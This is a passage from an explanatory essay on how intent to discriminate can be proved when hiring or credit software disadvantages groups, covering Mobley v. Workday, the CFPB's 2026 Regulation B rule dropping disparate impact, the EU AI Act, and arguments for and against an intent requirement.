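Suppose an investigator starts by putting the chance that the age gap in a hiring tool is deliberate at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If 90% of deliberate tools and 30% of accidental ones would have a gap that large, the gap triples the odds, and the chance rises to about 14%. The investigator then finds a message in which a manager asks for a feature that will keep older people out. If such messages turn up in 20% of deliberate cases and 0.1% of accidental ones, the message multiplies the odds by another 200, and the chance rises to about 97%.

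Finding no such message proves much less. With the same invented figures, it would lower the chance that the discrimination was deliberate only from 14% to about 11%, because most people who discriminate on purpose don't write it down.

Outcomes are occasionally so lopsided that they are enough to prove intent. In the 1880s, San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building. The city refused about 200 Chinese applicants but let about 80 non-Chinese people operate laundries in similar buildings. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the US Supreme Court found no reason for this except hostility to the applicants' race. Someone who wanted to discriminate through software today could easily produce a less obvious pattern.

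### Evidence from inside the organisation

In *Arlington Heights* (1977), a case about a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, the Supreme Court listed evidence that can reveal a hidden purpose, including the events leading up to a decision, departures from the usual procedure, and records of what officials said at the time. The case concerned a local government, but courts look for similar evidence when someone sues a company. Software developers often leave unusually detailed records of this kind.

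A written rule, such as the age limits that the EEOC said iTutorGroup had programmed, is the best evidence of what somebody chose. But a rule that explicitly uses one trait may not show whether it was meant to target another. Earnest's green-card rule explicitly used immigration status, but left open whether the purpose was to discriminate by national origin.

The history of the code can help show whether a harmful change was deliberate. Most developers use software that records who changed each line and when. Suppose lawyers make the first company in the opening example delete the age column from its hiring model, and the gap between older and younger applicants shrinks. A week later, an engineer who has seen those results adds graduation year. The model becomes no more accurate, but the gap returns. This would be much harder to explain as an accident than if the model had used graduation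 year from the start. For a language model, investigators would need the training examples, the instructions to raters and the edits to the prompt. Outsiders had none of the training records when they tried to work out why Grok consulted Elon Musk's views.

Internal messages can reveal a motive directly, but people joke and exaggerate, and they speak only for themselves. An engineer's rude remark about older workers doesn't establish what the person who approved the model wanted.

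Investigators can also ask which alternatives the company rejected. If it trained 200 equally accurate models and released the one with the largest age gap, a random pick would have had a 1 in 200 chance of selecting that model. The company may have chosen it because it was the cheapest to run, but then someone should have recorded that reason. If the company claims that it needs graduation year for accuracy, an expert can test the claim by retraining the model without it. If accuracy holds and the gap shrinks, the explanation looks like a pretext. US courts have long accepted this kind of proof in employment cases, where a worker can win by persuading the court that the employer's stated reason is false and that discrimination is the real one.

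What people do after a warning is good evidence of what they knew. Amazon's team tried to repair its résumé tool, whereas staff at St George's who knew about the weights let the admissions program keep running. But US law usually requires more than knowledge to prove intent. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for government jobs when over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Legislators could hardly have missed the effect on women, but the Court held that the law was intentional discrimination only if they chose it at least partly "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it. By this standard, most tolerated positions don't count as intentional.

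The organisation under suspicion holds nearly all this evidence. A person who sues can demand it, but usually only after persuading a judge that the complaint contains enough facts to suggest a violation. When the claim is one of intent, those facts may be in the evidence the person can't yet demand.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley faced this problem when he sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. He claimed in 2023 that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

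In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged enough facts to suggest that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She let his disparate-impact claims continue, since those don't require intent. She also accepted that a software supplier could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. Mobley had received one rejection early in the morning, which supported this argument by suggesting that no person had read his application.

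On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a *collective* for the age claim, which let other applicants aged 40 and over learn of the case and join it. More than 15,000 have joined. At that stage she only had to decide whether their situations seemed similar enough to Mobley's, not whether anyone had discriminated against them. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

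The plaintiffs then asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. In the first, it opposed the new classes, which it said could include millions of people, and called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Its lawyers pointed out that the case concerns three features: one compares résumés with job postings, another measures how well an application matches an opening, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

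In the second filing, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, arguing there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

Workday's point about its customers has some merit. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and a gap produced by one employer's settings might not exist at another. The applicants may therefore have too little in common to sue together, even if some of them have good claims. But if Workday says its customers made the decisions, and a customer says it relied on Workday's score, a rejected applicant could have trouble holding either responsible. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, which addresses the customer's argument but not Workday's.

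No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The age claim faces a further difficulty because two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that the age discrimination law allows disparate impact suits by employees but not by job applicants.

### The 2026 credit rule

Mobley's case survived its early stages because employment law recognises disparate impact. The federal agency in charge of credit rules now says that credit law does not recognise it.

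The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex, age and certain other traits. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, also referred to an *effects test*, another name for disparate impact. Under the official commentary, a lender could defend an unequal result by showing a legitimate business need that no fairer practice could reasonably meet equally well.

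On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule removing this test, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) concludes that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact.

The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the credit law. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits its purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Bureau found no similar phrase in the credit law. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, but the Bureau decided this couldn't make up for the missing words.

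The Bureau also worries that the threat of a lawsuit might lead lenders to adjust their policies to balance results by race, which could itself be unlawful discrimination. Lenders might also avoid new methods, including AI models that could extend credit to more people. The rule follows an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

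Under the new commentary, a seemingly neutral criterion still breaks the law if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. Because of the word "applied", a lender could be liable for buying an honestly built model to keep out a minority, if someone can prove that motive.

The Bureau didn't specify what that proof should look like. Lenders' representatives asked it to declare that statistical gaps alone can't establish intent, but it left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Bureau has told Congress it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. If only a fifth of deliberate cases leave a message that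 reveals intent, as in the invented example, a regulator that waits for one will miss the other four-fifths.

### The case against the rule

Most of the about 64,500 comments on the Bureau's proposal opposed it. Some critics argued that the Bureau had misread the 2015 housing case. The Supreme Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans and is worded much more like the credit law. The Bureau replied that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that makes sense only if the section covers unintended effects, and that the credit law has no similar exemption.

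Another argument comes from the credit law's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This seems to imply that some violations aren't intentional. The Bureau answers that Congress may have been distinguishing degrees of intent, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. That reading is possible but seems strained, because the more natural reason to consider how far a violation was intentional is that it might not have been intentional at all.

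In *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), consumer advocates also objected that the Bureau hadn't given "a single concrete example" of the harms it wanted to prevent. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. The court decisions support this claim less strongly than it implies. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact under the credit law with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that it applies. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

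Opponents have filed two lawsuits. In one, filed in Washington, DC, in May 2026, two fair-lending nonprofits and two consultancies argue that the rule is arbitrary, contradicts the statute and exceeds the Bureau's powers (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) adds that they also challenge the appointment of the Bureau's acting director, which could lead the court to strike down the rule without ruling on disparate impact. The plaintiffs must first show that the rule harms them, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sees as a possible obstacle.

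Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed it in October. They also challenge two other parts of the rule, which narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Neither suit has reached a final decision.

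A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask a judge to reject the Bureau's reading of the Act, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower could therefore persuade the court and still recover nothing for a loan refused while the rule was in effect.

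### Which laws still cover effects?

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit law against many lenders that aren't banks, similarly moved away from disparate impact. Neither agency can change other statutes. The Bureau's rule doesn't affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state laws (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026).

| Law | What it covers | Can an unintended effect break it? |
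|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the Bureau now reads it | Credit of all kinds | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | Yes, if the practice isn't justified |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment, by race, colour, sex, religion and national origin | Yes, if the practice isn't justified |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment of people aged 40 and over | Yes for employees, disputed for applicants |
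| New Jersey's 2025 rule | Housing, jobs, credit and other matters in the state | Yes, if the practice isn't justified |

Someone turned down for a mortgage can therefore still rely on federal housing law, while someone turned down for a car loan or credit card may have only state law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with their own strict rules. A national lender may keep testing its models because of these states, but a lender that doesn't operate in them has less reason to.

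State rules face challenges too. In *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association call the state's regime the most expansive and aggressive in the country.

### The European Union's approach

The EU's AI Act gives developers duties that apply whatever they intended. It classes most software for hiring or judging a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and identify gaps in the data. A separate article on cybersecurity requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and tampering with the ready-made models that a system builds on.

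A regulator can enforce these duties without finding out who caused a problem. If a hiring model has learned from a badly skewed sample, the developer should have checked the sample, whether the skew was accidental or meant to disguise discrimination. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically, and developers must keep technical documentation for ten years. Those records could later help establish intent.

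The cybersecurity article mainly concerns unauthorised outsiders, so it fits poorly when a chief executive orders the slant. The duty to examine data for bias would still apply if the slant led to discrimination or threatened people's safety or rights. A hidden preference for one web-hosting firm might fall outside both duties.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025 and covers techniques with either "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour. Separate EU equality laws already prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, in employment and some other fields.

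Intent still affects the penalty. When authorities set a fine under the AI Act, they must consider whether the violation was intentional or negligent.

### Should intent matter?

People who want liability to depend on intent argue that a lender whose model picked up a pattern nobody chose or noticed is less to blame than one that set out to exclude people, so calling both discriminators seems unfair. Almost every useful measure of credit risk, including income, affects some groups more than others. Under an effects test, a lender could therefore face a lawsuit over nearly any model it builds, and defending even a justified model costs money.

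An effects test can also push organisations into discriminating on purpose. In 2004 New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. Mortgage bankers make a similar argument against New Jersey's rule, which they believe pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

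This objection is strong against a lender that sets an easier cut-off for one race, but weaker against one that compares several equally accurate models before anyone applies and picks the one with the smallest gap. The second lender applies the same rule to every applicant, and unlike the firefighters, no applicant loses a result they had already earned. Some commenters on the credit rule added that lending doesn't have a fixed number of places, so approving more good borrowers from one group needn't mean rejecting others.

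The main argument against requiring intent is that it rewards lenders for not checking their models. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has an unjustified gap. Checking would cost $100,000 and a repair $2 million. Under an effects test, an unrepaired gap has a 20% chance of leading to a $20 million loss in court. If the lender doesn't check, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × $20 million, or $1.2 million. If it checks and repairs any gap it finds, its expected cost is $100,000 + 0.3 × $2 million, or $700,000, so checking is cheaper.

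If only intentional discrimination is illegal, a lender that doesn't test its model for discrimination faces almost no legal risk. A test would cost money and might produce a document showing that managers knew about a gap between groups. Lenders do have a business reason to test, since a model that overestimates a group's risk turns away good customers, but that reason applies only to mistakes that lose the lender money.

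The new commentary requires "the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" someone, which a lender that suspects a gap and refuses to check probably doesn't have. The Bureau's remark about recklessness probably doesn't close this loophole, because it was about disregarding the law, not ignoring a possible effect on a group.

An intent requirement also makes masking safer for the discriminator. Masking stays illegal, but the victim has to prove intent, and a careful discriminator avoids leaving evidence of it. Under an effects test, the victim can win by showing that an equally good model would have done less harm. But if Barocas and Selbst are right that most discrimination through data mining is unintentional, masking is a smaller problem than accidental discrimination, which nobody has a legal duty to repair under an intent requirement.

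Courts and regulators can use effects to decide what needs fixing and intent to decide who deserves punishment. Federal employment law works roughly this way. In a disparate-impact case, a court can order an employer to change its practice and pay lost wages, but punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. This seems better than using intent for both purposes. An honest employer may resent paying for an unintended fault, but the rejected applicant did nothing wrong either and had no chance to find it.

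Tolerated positions are harder to fit into this scheme. Someone who keeps a harmful model after a clear warning seems to deserve more than an order to repair it, but penalizing knowledge more heavily would again give lenders a reason to avoid finding out. One remedy is to protect lenders that test themselves. In 1996 Congress made the results of lenders' voluntary self-tests confidential in credit discrimination cases, if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. But Regulation B limits this protection to tests that create new information, such as sending pretend applicants to a branch. It doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, which is the test most likely to reveal what a model has learned.
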